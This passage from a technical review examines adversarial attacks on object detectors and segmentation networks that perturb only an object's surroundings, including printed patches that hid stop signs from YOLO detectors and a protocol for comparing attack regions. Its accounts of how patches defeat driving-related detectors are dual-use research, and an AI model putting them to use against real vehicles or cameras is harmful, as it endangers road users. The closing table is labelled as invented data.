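The attack lowers the detector's confidence in the sign. It also pushes the detector's intermediate features towards those it computes for the same picture with a grey rectangle over the sign. This second goal guides the search when the sign itself remains intact. With both goals and an adaptive step size, the attack hid the sign from YOLOv3 in up to 66.6% of test photographs and from YOLOv5 in up to 58.6%. Without the second goal, the best rates were 64.8% and 52.6%.

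Lin and colleagues then trained a new panel for a driving simulator and put it under a stop sign. As a simulated car approached, YOLOv3 missed the sign for 59% of a nine-second video. It never missed the sign without the panel. Most of the failures came in the final five seconds, when the car was close and the panel took up more of the view. The comparison was with a bare sign, so an ordinary panel might also have caused some of the misses. However, a panel made with plain projected gradient descent hid the sign for only 37% of the video, which suggests that the panel's pattern mattered.

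With a printed panel and a real sign, the attack was unstable at long range and stopped working at about 50 degrees to either side. It can still work from straight ahead, the angle that matters most for a driver.

Other printed patches have had mixed results. Lee and Kolter used a patch printed on ordinary paper to suppress detections on a live webcam, including those of moving objects, but it had less effect on distant objects. The first patches that Pavlitskaya and colleagues printed didn't bring any object below the detection threshold. Training with varied colours, sizes and rotations raised the success rate to 56.1%, well below the best digital result. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) reports that a patch four feet square on the roof of a Jeep, filmed from a drone, didn't suppress neighbouring objects as intended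 in any frame.

### Replacing the whole background

In *Attack Anything*, Lian, Mei and colleagues (2024) gave the attacker far more space. They kept the pixels of every labelled object in COCO photographs and replaced everything else with one universal pattern, with no limit on how much each pixel could change. The background no longer resembled the original scene.

They also built a physical version with an LED screen behind a bottle of cola and recorded how often each detector found the bottle. The optimised patterns in this table come from the same detector that they attack:

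| Detector | COCO precision: original, noise, optimised | Bottle found: clean, noise, optimised |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5x | 68.9, 59.3, 26.1 | 100%, 85%, 0% |
| YOLOv3 | 66.1, 57.4, 36.0 | 100%, 47%, 5% |
| Faster R-CNN | 59.0, 47.4, 38.5 | 100%, 43%, 14% |
| Swin Transformer | 68.1, 59.4, 56.7 | 100%, 99%, 4% |

Random noise did substantial damage here, unlike in the corner-patch experiment. For Faster R-CNN, it accounts for more than half of the drop on COCO, and it hid the bottle in 57% of frames. Some of the harm therefore comes from removing the normal background, or from putting objects against something very unlike the training pictures. Only the drop beyond that caused by random noise is due to optimising the pattern.

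The attack worked better on the lone bottle than on COCO. Lian and colleagues found that most failures involved objects surrounded by other objects, such as passengers in a bus or a phone in front of people. The attack leaves the pixels of all labelled objects unchanged, so much of the context around a passenger, including the bus, stays the same. An attacker trying to hide only that passenger could alter the bus as well.

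The LED test is also less strict than the digital one. Light from the screen can reflect off the bottle or change the camera's exposure, so the bottle's own pixels may change too. And few attackers could fill the entire view behind an object with a screen.

On COCO, the pattern optimised on Swin Transformer did only slightly more harm to it than noise, probably because the search failed to find a stronger one. Patterns optimised on several convolutional detectors hurt Swin more, the most harmful lowering its precision to 54.0. In the physical test, Swin's own pattern hid the bottle from it in 96% of frames. These outside-only experiments provide little evidence about newer designs, because Swin is the only transformer detector they test and they include no open-vocabulary detectors, which look for objects described in free text.

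Lian and colleagues also put their pattern on the object alone, on the background alone, and on both, using a 3D car that turned through 360 degrees in front of a plain grey background. All four detectors found the car in every frame when the pattern was on the car. When the pattern was on the background, YOLOv3 found the car in 0% of frames, YOLOv5s in 80%, Faster R-CNN in 97%, and Swin in 100%.

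The YOLOv3 comparison favours the background because the attack optimised the pattern to surround objects, not to cover them, so the result may overstate how much the background matters relative to the car. ACTIVE, an earlier texture designed for vehicles, reduced YOLOv5s's detection rate to 42%, while the background pattern reduced it only to 80%, but ACTIVE barely worked against YOLOv3. A fair comparison would require optimising a separate pattern for each region on the same detector.

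## How network design decides the reach of outside perturbations in segmentation

Segmentation networks differ in how much of the picture can influence the label of one pixel. In a 2019 study, presented at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2020, Nakka and Salzmann tested whether this affects how easily an attacker can hide cars and people by perturbing only the static parts of a street scene. Of the five networks they attacked, the one that uses the least context was the hardest to fool, and perturbations 100 pixels or more from any movable object had almost no effect on it.

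Nakka and Salzmann counted people, riders and six kinds of vehicle as movable, and eleven classes as static, including poles, vegetation and sky. They designed the attack to give every pixel of a movable object the label of the nearest static class, so that a car would be labelled as road, and to leave all other labels unchanged. They used 150 Cityscapes photographs in which vehicles cover at least 8% of the image, because results on very small objects might not be representative.

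The five networks gather context in different ways:

- FCN, an early convolutional design, has no special mechanism for gathering context, so each output depends on a limited area.
- DRN uses dilated convolutions, whose filters skip positions in order to cover a wider area.
- PSPNet uses pooling, which means that it averages features over large parts of the image.
- PSANet and DANet use attention, which combines features from all positions in proportions that depend on the image.

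The table shows the share of pixels on movable objects that took the label the attacker wanted.

| Network | Budget 0.001 | Budget 0.01 | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 5% | 29% | 55% | 61% |
| DRN | 6% | 56% | 84% | 86% |
| DANet | 5% | 79% | 90% | 90% |
| PSANet | 14% | 85% | 90% | 90% |
| PSPNet | 12% | 85% | 89% | 90% |

At a budget of 0.01, or about 2.5 of the 255 colour levels, the attack relabelled 79% to 85% of the pixels in the networks with pooling or attention, but only 29% in FCN. The search stopped at 90% success, so those networks look alike at larger budgets, and the attack probably never needed a budget as large as 0.5. In a later experiment with the same perturbation region, Nakka and Salzmann report a maximum change of 0.02 for PSANet and 0.07 for FCN.

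FCN is more robust than the others but still vulnerable. At a budget of 0.1, the overlap between its labels for movable objects before and after the attack was only 0.13, where 1 would mean no change. Many pixels that didn't switch to the nearest static label probably switched to some other wrong one.

Limiting the perturbation's Euclidean norm instead of the change per pixel gave a similar ranking of the networks. With the largest steps, the attack relabelled 36% of the pixels in FCN, 64% in DRN and 79% to 84% in the other three. Outside the target region, more than 98% of pixels kept their labels, so the output still looked like an ordinary street.

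### Perturbations far from the object

Nakka and Salzmann then kept the perturbation at least a set distance from every movable object, with a budget of 0.5.

| Network | No gap | 50 pixels | 100 pixels | 150 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 64% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| DRN | 86% | 22% | 3% | 1% |
| DANet | 90% | 81% | 43% | 10% |
| PSPNet | 90% | 73% | 60% | 23% |
| PSANet | 90% | 71% | 65% | 47% |

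FCN's fall from 64% to 2% suggests that the attack on it worked mainly through pixels right beside the objects. PSANet was still badly affected at a distance of 150 pixels, more than a quarter of the image's height. With the Euclidean limit, the attack at that distance relabelled 44% of the pixels in PSANet and none in PSPNet.

Some of the decline with distance occurs because the attacker has fewer pixels to perturb. A car 300 pixels wide and 140 high covers 8% of a 1,024 by 512 image. If it stands near the middle, a gap of 150 pixels on every side rules out about half the picture. This doesn't explain the differences between the networks, though, because the gap left the attacker nearly the same area for each.

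### How pooling and attention carry a change across the image

In PSPNet, a change to a distant wall can reach a car's label as follows:

1. Convolutional layers turn the image into a grid of features, each computed mostly from nearby pixels.
2. The network averages these features over the whole grid and over several smaller areas.
3. It attaches the averages to the features at every position.
4. The last layers choose each position's label from its own features and the averages together.

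Suppose perturbing the wall raises one feature by 10 at 5% of the positions. The average over the whole grid then rises by 0.5, and this higher average helps determine the car's label even though the car's own features have not changed. But each position has a fixed share in the average, so the attacker must change many positions, or a few by a lot, to shift it much.

Attention removes that limit. In its standard form, the network computes a score $a_{ij}$ for how relevant position j is to position i, converts the scores into weights, and combines the content $v_j$ from all positions:

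$$m_{ij}=\frac{e^{a_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{a_{ik}}},\qquad y_i=\sum_j m_{ij}v_j.$$

The weights for each position i add up to 1. If there are 1,000 positions with equal scores, each has a weight of 0.001, as in plain averaging. Suppose perturbing one position on the wall raises its score for the car's position by 6.9. Because $e^{6.9}$ is about 1,000, its weight rises to about 0.5, and about half of the combined content at the car's position comes from that position on the wall. The attacker can also change the content, since both the score and the content depend on the wall's pixels.

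Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) report in *Corrupting Attention* that detectors can depend heavily on this step. They attacked DETR, a transformer detector, by pushing the attention scores at detected objects towards equality, so that each object's position received the same average of the whole image. Its precision on COCO fell from 42.1 to 0.97 with a budget of 8/255, while random noise of the same size left it at 39.9. The attack could change every pixel, including those on the objects, so it shows that attention matters but not what an attacker limited to the surroundings could achieve.

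Jayasundara and colleagues also found that the attack was weaker when it targeted the attention weights instead of the scores. DETR then kept a precision of 7.96, because converting scores into weights greatly shrinks the gradients. When an outside-only attack fails against an attention network, the reason may therefore be a poor choice of loss.

### How little of the surroundings is enough

Nakka and Salzmann also searched for the most effective places to perturb. They divided the static area into rectangular blocks, each 60 by 120 pixels on Cityscapes, and gave each block its own mask $P_t$. The search minimises

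$$\lambda_2\sum_t\|P_t\circ\delta\|_2+\lambda_1\|\delta\|_2^2+J_{\text{attack}}(\delta),$$

where $J_{\text{attack}}$ is the two-mask loss described earlier. The second term keeps the whole perturbation small. The first is a group-sparsity penalty, which drives most blocks to exactly zero.

The penalty sets the perturbation in many blocks to exactly zero because it uses the norm of each block rather than its square. A block with norm r has a penalty of $\lambda_2 r$, which falls at the same rate however small r becomes. A block therefore keeps a non-zero perturbation only if that perturbation lowers the rest of the loss by more than this penalty. A squared penalty would fall more and more slowly as r approached zero, so many blocks would keep small perturbations.

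Nakka and Salzmann ranked the blocks by the norm of their perturbations and kept only the highest-ranked ones. They then ran the search again on those blocks without the group-sparsity penalty. On Cityscapes, this relabelled the following shares of pixels on movable objects:

| Network | 25% of static area | 15% | 10% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 12% | 6% | 4% | 1% |
| DRN | 23% | 13% | 9% | 4.5% |
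| DANet | 64% | 43% | 30% | 21% |
| PSPNet | 70% | 54% | 42% | 21% |
| PSANet | 78% | 71% | 64% | 44% |

Five per cent of the static area is at most about 24,000 pixels, or between three and four blocks. On PASCAL VOC, perturbing 5% of the background changed the predicted label of 69% of the object pixels in PSANet and 12% in FCN.

On PASCAL VOC, the search's success against PSANet rose from 68% to 80% when the perturbed area shrank from 25% to 10%. A smaller area can never help an ideal search, so this search was imperfect.

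Nakka and Salzmann's experiments don't establish their conclusion that an attacker could make movable objects essentially disappear by adding a small sticker to the scene. They computed each of these perturbations for one photograph, with access to its pixel values, and did not print any. When the perturbation covered 5% of the static area, PSANet also failed to give the intended label to more than half of the target pixels. The changes reached about 0.10, or 25 colour levels, five times the largest change allowed in Wong and colleagues' depth experiments.

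A sticker would need one pattern that works in many scenes. Nakka and Salzmann tested such a pattern in a rectangle at the centre of the image, where pixels could change by up to 0.3. They optimised it on 100 Cityscapes images and evaluated it on 400 others. A rectangle covering 9% of the image changed the labels of 18% of all pixels in FCN, 28% in DRN, 42% in DANet, 83% in PSPNet and 90% in PSANet. In FCN, the changed labels stayed in and around the rectangle.

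Perturbing a rectangle covering 2.3% of the image changed 60% of PSANet's labels, so nearly all of the changed labels were outside the rectangle. But on PASCAL VOC, a rectangle covering 1% of the image changed only 4% of the labels in PSANet, compared with 6% in FCN. This test counted any changed label as a success and let the rectangle cover objects, so it shows how far the damage spreads, not how often objects disappear.

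### Finding the fooled pixels

An outside-only attack can make a network mislabel a car by altering pixels on the road or a building. Searching for altered pixels would therefore miss the car, so Nakka and Salzmann looked for it by examining the network's intermediate features at each position.

For each layer, they used training images to compute the average features of each class, $\mu_c$, and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how features usually vary around those averages. A position with features z then gets the score

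$$C(z)=\max_c\left[-(z-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)\right].$$

Each layer's score for a pixel is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance from the pixel's features to the nearest class. This distance is measured relative to the class's usual variation. For example, if a class has a single feature with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 is three standard deviations away and scores −9. Features typical of some class score close to zero. A small classifier combines the scores from all layers and predicts whether the attack caused the model to misclassify that pixel.

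The method presumably works because the attack pulls a car's features towards those of road without making them typical of either class. Nakka and Salzmann measured its performance as the probability that a randomly chosen fooled pixel looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one; guessing would give 0.5. The probability was 0.87 to 0.92 when the attacker could perturb the whole static area and 0.82 to 0.94 when the attack used only selected blocks.

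Adding up the scores over the image also detected attacks, with results of 0.87 to 1.00 on the same measure. An older method that compares labels across overlapping crops reached only 0.50 to 0.61, although it had worked well against attacks that change the whole label map. But the attacks tested here did not try to avoid detection. An attacker who knew about the scoring method could add a term to the loss that keeps the car's features typical of road.

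### Are more accurate networks more exposed?

Nakka and Salzmann conclude that more accurate segmentation networks are more sensitive to outside perturbations, because using context improves accuracy but also lets perturbations affect distant objects. PSPNet and PSANet fit this claim. They have the highest mIoU on clean images, at 0.73 and 0.72, and are among the easiest to fool.

Accuracy tracks exposure less closely in the other three networks. DRN is slightly less accurate than FCN (0.64 compared with 0.66), but at a budget of 0.01 the attack relabelled 56% of the target pixels in DRN and 29% in FCN. DANet is about as accurate as FCN, at 0.67, yet the attack relabelled 79% of its target pixels. The amount of context a network uses therefore predicts its exposure better than its accuracy does.

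Five networks are too few to establish whether the use of context determines how far a perturbation reaches, and these five also differ in other ways. FCN, PSPNet, PSANet and DANet share the same basic convolutional design (ResNet), which makes comparing them fairer, but DRN has a different one. A better test would train one network with and without its context module and attack both versions. Saha and colleagues did something similar for a detector when they narrowed its filters.

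### Transformer segmenters

Later work on transformers supports the explanation based on context. *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) places a 150 by 150 pixel patch in the lower right corner of images from ADE20K, a dataset of varied scenes. It uses the attack by Xie and colleagues to try to replace the entire label map. One target swaps every label for one absent from the scene, and the other consists of strips with random labels. The table gives the mIoU between the network's output and the attacker's target, so a higher mIoU means a more successful attack.

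| Network | Attention | Swapped labels | Strips |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPerNet with ConvNeXt | None | 5.9 | 4.7 |
| FCN with ResNet-101 | None | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| FPN with PoolFormer | None | 9.6 | 9.5 |
| UPerNet with Swin | Local | 20.8 | 16.5 |
| SeMask with Swin | Local | 29.3 | 26.1 |
| Nonlocal with ResNet-50 | Global | 40.4 | 38.7 |
| Segmenter with ViT | Global | 74.6 | 64.2 |
| UPerNet with DeiT | Global | 79.2 | 85.1 |

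The three UPerNet rows are the most useful comparison because those networks share the part that produces the labels. With swapped labels, the attacker's score rises from 5.9 without attention to 20.8 with local attention, which is restricted to parts of the image, and to 79.2 with global attention. Attention matters more than whether the network is a transformer. Nonlocal, a convolutional network with global attention, was fairly easy to attack, while PoolFormer, which is built like a transformer but averages over small neighbourhoods instead of using attention, was hard.

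Yuan and colleagues also changed the attention step by capping the weight any position could have and randomly ignoring some positions. This lowered the attacker's score by up to about 20 points on average for networks with global attention and 10 for those with local attention. This is stronger evidence that the patch exerts its influence through attention, because it compares the same network with and without the change. However, the attack targeted every pixel in the image, so the results don't show how often a corner patch could hide one chosen car without changing the other labels.

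Yuan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which image classifiers with global attention were more robust than those with local attention when the attacker could perturb every pixel. They suggest that a classifier with global attention can use evidence from elsewhere in the image when an attack disrupts the most informative part. In segmentation, however, global attention can spread the effect of one patch to many labels.

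### Attacks that combine the object with its surroundings

*SwitchPatch* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack whose effect depends on a separate object, such as a traffic cone. The adversarial patch is on the stop sign that the attacker wants to hide, so this is not an outside-only attack, though it might look like one. The cone stands near the sign without touching it and acts as a trigger.

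In one version, a segmentation network labels the patched sign correctly until the cone appears, and then labels it as a building. On Cityscapes, the attack produced both results for 92.1% of images with DeepLabV3, and for 90.2% and 91.0% with the transformers SegFormer and SETR. The patch is the same with and without the cone, so the context alone must cause the change of label. But the attacker altered the sign to make its label depend on the cone, so the experiment provides little evidence about how context affects an unaltered sign.

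In a physical test on the detector YOLOv5, the trigger worked only at short range. The attack hid the sign in 95.5% of cases when the cone was within 5 cm and in 51.5% when it was 15 to 20 cm away. Beyond 30 cm, the cone had a negligible effect. Jiang and colleagues attribute the short range to the detector's receptive field and to the limited range of cone positions used when designing the patch.

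Their segmentation experiments also show that a network can look robust merely because of how the attack searches for a perturbation. The loss gave pixels on the sign a weight of 0.9 and all other pixels 0.2. Without this weighting, the attack's success rate fell from 83.1% to 10.7% on SegFormer, but only from 90.3% to 87.8% on DeepLabV3. Someone who ran only the unweighted attack might have concluded that SegFormer, the transformer, was much safer. Comparisons of attacks that perturb only the surroundings can mislead in the same way.

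### Newer detectors and promptable segmentation

Many newer detectors use deformable attention, which combines content from only a few sampled points for each position, so one perturbed area can no longer directly influence every position. This makes distant influence harder to exploit but doesn't rule it out. Jayasundara and colleagues describe an earlier attack that uses two patches. One redirects the sampling points of nearby positions towards the other, which contains the adversarial pattern.

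There is less evidence for the Segment Anything models, which outline whatever object a user indicates with a point, a box or, in SAM3, a short phrase. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*, computed a single perturbation for many videos. With text prompts, it reduced the average mIoU of SAM3 and two related models from 70.2 to 4.6 on videos from the SA-CO dataset. The perturbation covered the whole frame, including the object. Their review of earlier attacks on these models mentions none confined to an object's surroundings, and there is no known test of SAM3 that perturbs only the surroundings.

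An outside-only test of SAM3 should probably start with phrase prompts. Given a phrase such as "yellow bus", the model computes an overall score for whether the target is anywhere in the frame, as well as scores for particular locations. A perturbation far from the bus might lower the overall score. A box prompt already gives the model the target's location, and Zhou and colleagues found box prompts harder to attack than the other kinds, so the test should report results for each kind of prompt separately.

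## Reading the two results together

Running the inside-only and outside-only attacks on the same object has four possible outcomes. The table applies when a whole-image attack with the same budget hides the object.

| Which constrained attack works | Natural reading | Rival explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | The model needs evidence from both the object and its context | The budget is so large that changing almost any region would work | Lower the budget until one attack fails, and attack random regions of the same area |
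| Inside-only | The evidence comes mainly from the object | The outside-only search was poor | Use more restarts, more steps and a different loss |
| Outside-only | The evidence comes mainly from the context | The surroundings have many more pixels, or the attack changed the object's edge | Match the areas and leave a gap around the object |
| Neither | Intact evidence in either region is enough to keep the object in the output | Both attacks needed a larger budget | Find the smallest budget at which each attack works |

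The rival explanations are often plausible. For instance, the diffusion attack by Zhao and colleagues usually fooled the classifier even when it redrew a random region.

The last row is the easiest to misread. Let ε_in, ε_out and ε_all be the smallest budgets at which the inside-only, outside-only and whole-image attacks work. If every pixel's effect is proportional to its change, as in the first-order estimate, then

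$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\text{all}}}=\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\text{in}}}+\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\text{out}}}.$$

Suppose the inside-only attack needs 12/255 and the outside-only attack needs 6/255. By the formula, the whole-image attack needs 4/255. At 5/255, both constrained attacks fail and the whole-image attack succeeds, even though neither region is protecting the object from changes to the other. If the whole-image attack worked at 2/255, the two parts of the perturbation would be strengthening each other, which would be better evidence that intact context had kept the object in the output. The formula is approximate, so small departures from it mean little.

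### Why a failed attack proves less than a successful one

Anyone can verify a successful attack by running the model on the perturbed image, regardless of how the attacker found the perturbation. If the object is missing from the model's output and only permitted pixels have changed, then those pixels have enough influence to hide that object at that budget.

A failed attack may mean that the model is robust, or that the attacker had too small a budget or too few pixels. Wong and colleagues could not make a depth network predict a whole scene as 30% nearer or farther with a budget of 0.002, but came close with 0.02. An attack can also fail because of its loss, as when Jiang and colleagues attacked SegFormer without giving extra weight to the sign's pixels.

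Sometimes the search uses gradients that don't match those of the system under attack. Saha and colleagues added a blur in front of their detector, and it stopped patches designed without accounting for the blur but not patches designed with it. Testers can check for this problem by trying perturbations computed on another network, or an attack that only queries the model. If either works where the direct attack failed, the direct attack failed because of its search.

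If the perturbation can be any size, an inside-only attacker could paint a pedestrian over with road, so an inside-only attack that still fails probably has a bug. An outside-only attack can fail whatever the size limit, because the model's output for the object may not depend on the pixels outside it.

If each random start of a search has a 5% chance of finding a successful perturbation, the chance that 20 independent starts all fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With 60 starts, it is about 5%. Sixty failures are therefore decent evidence that this search rarely succeeds, but a better search might still find a successful perturbation.

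A separate test can make one explanation of a failed attack more likely. Wong and colleagues tried to make a network predict the depths of a street scene upside down, but missed the target depths by about 15% even with the largest perturbation they allowed. When they gave the network photographs that really were upside down, it still predicted near surfaces at the bottom, where the sky now was, and far ones at the top. This suggests that the attack failed because the network had learned to predict near surfaces at the bottom of street photographs. For a network trained on indoor scenes, which don't have this bias, a vertical flip was easier to produce than a horizontal one.

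A failed attack proves robustness only if there is also a certificate, a mathematical proof that no permitted perturbation can change the output. The simplest certificate is a proof that every pixel the attack may change lies outside the output's receptive field. An attack that seems to have no effect is weaker evidence. When Saha and colleagues narrowed YOLOv2's filters, the patch left the average score almost unchanged, but the score for sheep fell by 1.2 points and the score for motorbikes rose by 0.7, so the patch evidently still affected some of the detector's output.

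Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025), in *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, built a classifier that comes close to such a guarantee. One transformer processes the whole image and selects the patches that seem to show the object. A second transformer classifies the object, with attention weights to and from all other patches set to exactly zero. Changes to those patches, however large, cannot affect the second transformer as long as the selection stays the same. But the guarantee covers only this second stage, because the first transformer still processes the whole image and an attacker limited to the surroundings could try to change the selection.

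### Influence is not the same as reliance

A successful outside-only attack shows that some pattern in the surroundings can change the model's output. That isn't enough to conclude that the model relies on context in ordinary photographs, where nobody has designed the pattern.

A simple model shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a detector's score for a car includes a weighted sum of 10,000 values from the surroundings, where each weight is either +0.001 or −0.001. If the values vary independently from photograph to photograph with a standard deviation of 0.2, most of their effects cancel, and the sum has a standard deviation of 0.001 × 0.2 × √10,000 = 0.02. An attacker who can move each value by 0.03 can choose the changes so that they all push the score in the same direction. This shifts the score by 0.001 × 0.03 × 10,000 = 0.3, or 15 times the standard deviation of the sum. Random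 changes of the same size typically shift the score by only 0.003.

However, real pixels are not independent. A wet road changes thousands of pixel values together, and if the weights follow the same pattern, the road could have a large effect without any attacker, so the size of this ordinary effect has to be measured.

Saha and colleagues attributed the effect of their corner patch to the detector's use of surrounding objects and scene. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) cites the result as evidence of how much predictions depend on contextual cues. But the control patches in the same corner barely changed the detector's precision, which shows that it made little use of what was originally there, even though the optimised patch could still influence it from that position.

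The controls don't show that the detector ignores context in general, either. The patch covered only one corner, so the road, neighbouring objects and most of the buildings behind a car were still visible. Testing whether the detector needs these surroundings would require removing or replacing them.

### Testing for reliance without an attacker

The mildest test adds random noise to one region at a time. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, did this with object masks on about 5,000 photographs in ten classes. They used seven noise levels, with standard deviations from 30/255 to 210/255, and ten random draws at each level. If a_in is a classifier's accuracy with noise on the object, a_out its accuracy with noise on the surroundings and ā the average of the two, their measure of relative sensitivity to the object is

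$$\frac{a_{\text{out}}-a_{\text{in}}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}.$$

The denominator is the largest gap possible at that average accuracy. A classifier that scores 90% with noise on the surroundings and 70% with noise on the object has an average of 80%, so the largest possible gap is 40 points. Its actual gap is 20 points, which gives a sensitivity of 0.5. A negative value means that noise on the surroundings lowered accuracy more.

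On average, classifiers were more sensitive to noise on the object than on its surroundings, but the reverse was true for many pictures of ships and birds. Moayeri and colleagues repeated the test with noise of equal Euclidean norm in the two regions, to allow for their difference in area, and got similar results. Noise leaves the scene recognisable, so this test may miss a dependence on things like the presence of water around a ship.

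Another test removes a neighbouring object. In *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) cut objects out of photographs and had a separate network fill the holes with plausible background. They tested a classifier that scores each of 80 object categories in COCO photographs. Its score for "keyboard" should be higher with the monitors removed than with the keyboard removed, but in one example it was 1.99 with only the monitors removed and 4.67 with only the keyboard removed.

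Shetty and colleagues found such reversals in 34% of cases when they considered the neighbour whose removal lowered the score most. For computer mice the rate was above 90%, even though the classifier's average precision for mice on ordinary photographs was 0.88. A classifier can therefore be accurate on ordinary photographs and still rely heavily on context.

They also tested a segmentation network, UperNet. Removing a car noticeably changed how accurately the network segmented the road in 21% of images and the pavement in 22%. Removing most other objects had little effect on most categories, so these changes probably weren't caused by the way the hole was filled.

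In a further check on unedited photographs, the overlap between predicted and true road was 0.86 in scenes with cars and 0.68 in scenes without them. For pavement, it was 0.67 and 0.40. Streets without cars may differ in other ways, such as having less clearly marked roads. When Shetty and colleagues trained the network on edited images, the road score in scenes without cars rose only to 0.72, so the missing cars may explain only part of the gap.

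### Replacing all of the surroundings

Blanking out everything around an object puts it in a new and unusual context, a grey background. Meivar and Avidan (2026), in *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free*, measured the effect of this on ten pretrained image models. Each model had to match an object in one photograph to an object of the same category in another, using only the features at the object's own position. Meivar and Avidan replaced everything outside the object's mask with grey and compared the share of correct matches with the share on the full photograph.

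DINOv2 kept the largest share of its accuracy, falling from 88.2% to 59.3%, and EVA-02-MIM kept the smallest, falling from 66.3% to 18.5%. On average, the ten models kept about 20% of their accuracy on the smallest third of objects and about 80% on the largest third. Making a 5-pixel ring around the object visible again barely helped, which suggests that the missing evidence was not at the object's edge.

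Part of the loss in accuracy came from the grey background itself. The features of wrongly matched objects tended to resemble those of objects on plain backgrounds, and a third of the wrong matches were kites, which people usually photograph against the sky. To check whether the grey explained the whole loss, Meivar and Avidan pasted objects from another dataset into random real scenes. Accuracy fell for all ten models, and for eight of them it fell at least as much as with grey.

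The convolutional model in the study, ConvNeXt, kept 66% of its accuracy without context, and a transformer with similar training kept 59%. Yuan and colleagues found a much larger difference with their corner patch, which was far more successful against a segmentation network with global attention than against one built on ConvNeXt. The comparison is loose because the tasks and networks differ, but it suggests that one network can use an object's surroundings about as much as another and still be much harder to attack from a distant corner.

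Meivar and Avidan say they measure how much a model depends on context, not whether that dependence is a mistake. A blurred grey shape on a desk probably is a computer mouse, and a model that uses the desk to recognise it is making a reasonable inference. How much a model relies on context depends on the task as well as the network. On another dataset, where the task was to find the same individual object, DINOv2 kept 98% of its accuracy without context.

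Zlotnikov and colleagues applied a similar test to five detectors, including the recent YOLO26M, RF-DETR and D-FINE. They pasted single objects from COCO photographs onto real scenes that contained no detectable objects. The number of missed objects per image rose by 90% to 227%, while false detections fell. These increases are relative, so a detector that seldom missed objects before may have missed only a few more.

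They ranked each pairing of object and new background by how often that kind of object and scene occur together, compared with chance. A pizza, for instance, fits a pizzeria well and a Zen garden badly. For the worst-matched fifth of pairs, the share of objects with any candidate box in the right place fell by 22.5%. It fell by only 3.6% for the middle fifth, so pasting itself probably explains little of the larger drop. Confidence hardly changed among objects that still had a box, but that average excludes the objects that lost theirs.

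The pattern also appeared in unedited photographs, which makes it less likely that editing caused it. The detectors missed 29% to 66% more objects in the least typical scenes than in the middle fifth ranked by typicality. They also missed 8% to 23% more in the most typical scenes, so a more familiar context does not always help. However, objects in unusual scenes could also be harder to detect because they are smaller or partly covered.

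Resistance to attack and reliance on context can even increase together. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, compared 20 adversarially trained classifiers with ordinary ones, using objects pasted onto backgrounds from either their own category or a random one. Random backgrounds lowered one adversarially trained network's accuracy by 18.9% in relative terms, compared with 9.7% for its ordinary counterpart. Nine of the ten networks trained against attacks with a Euclidean limit showed a larger drop in percentage points than the ordinary ones, but only five of the ten trained against a maximum-norm limit did.

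They explain the difference with a linear model that can use features of both the object and the background. If the model uses only the object, an attacker with a Euclidean limit can concentrate the whole perturbation there. Training against that attacker encourages the model to use the background too, because the attacker then has to divide the perturbation between the two. Under a maximum-norm limit, the attacker can change the background without changing the object any less, so the model gains from using the background only if its features are harder to disturb. Resistance to attack is therefore poor evidence that a classifier ignores an object's surroundings.

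### A protocol for comparing the regions

No published study appears to have run all of these checks on one set of objects. A sound comparison would go roughly as follows:

1. Before attacking, choose objects that the model finds in the clean images, and record their sizes.
2. Exclude a ring of one or two pixels around each object from every attack, to rule out edge effects.
3. Attack the whole image, the object alone and the surroundings alone, with the same loss and at several budgets. Continue each search until more steps stop helping.
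4. Restart every attack the same number of times from random noise, and report how many successes each restart adds.
5. In each region, add random noise that moves every value up or down by the full budget. This noise has the same maximum norm as the attack and at least as large a Euclidean norm.
6. Attack a region of the surroundings with the same number of pixels as the object, in several positions.
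7. Repeat the outside-only attack with wider gaps, such as 50 and 100 pixels. Include equal-area regions at each distance, so that distance and area don't change together.
8. Replace the surroundings without an attacker. As a control, cut out each object and paste it back into its own scene.
9. Count full hiding, partial hiding, mislabelling and damage elsewhere separately.

For a segmentation network, an object might count as fully hidden when at least 90% of its pixels take labels from the surroundings, and as partly hidden when between 30% and 90% do. It is mislabelled if less than 30% of it is hidden but most of it takes the label of another kind of object. A detector needs a different definition of partial hiding, such as when it still predicts a box for the object but with much lower confidence. The experimenter should fix the thresholds before looking at the results.

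Because every attack uses the same objects, the best comparison is object by object. Two attacks that each hide half of the cars might hide the same half or opposite halves, and the totals would be the same either way.

### An invented example with 100 cars

The following numbers are invented. Suppose researchers attack a segmentation network on 100 cars, with a budget of 4/255 and ten restarts. The first four columns of numbers add up to 100. The last column counts the images in which more than 2% of the pixels outside the car also changed label.

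| Run (invented data) | Fully hidden | Partly hidden | Mislabelled | Little change | Damage elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 92 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Car only | 48 | 30 | 14 | 8 | 3 |
| Surroundings only | 61 | 24 | 3 | 12 | 22 |
| Equal area beside the car | 17 | 25 | 2 | 56 | 6 |
| Surroundings, 50-pixel gap | 34 | 27 | 2 | 37 | 18 |
| Surroundings, 100-pixel gap | 12 | 21 | 1 | 66 | 15 |
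| Random noise on the car | 0 | 2 | 1 | 97 | 0 |
| Random noise on the surroundings | 0 | 1 | 0 | 99 | 1 |
| New street, no attacker | 4 | 9 | 2 | 85 | not counted |

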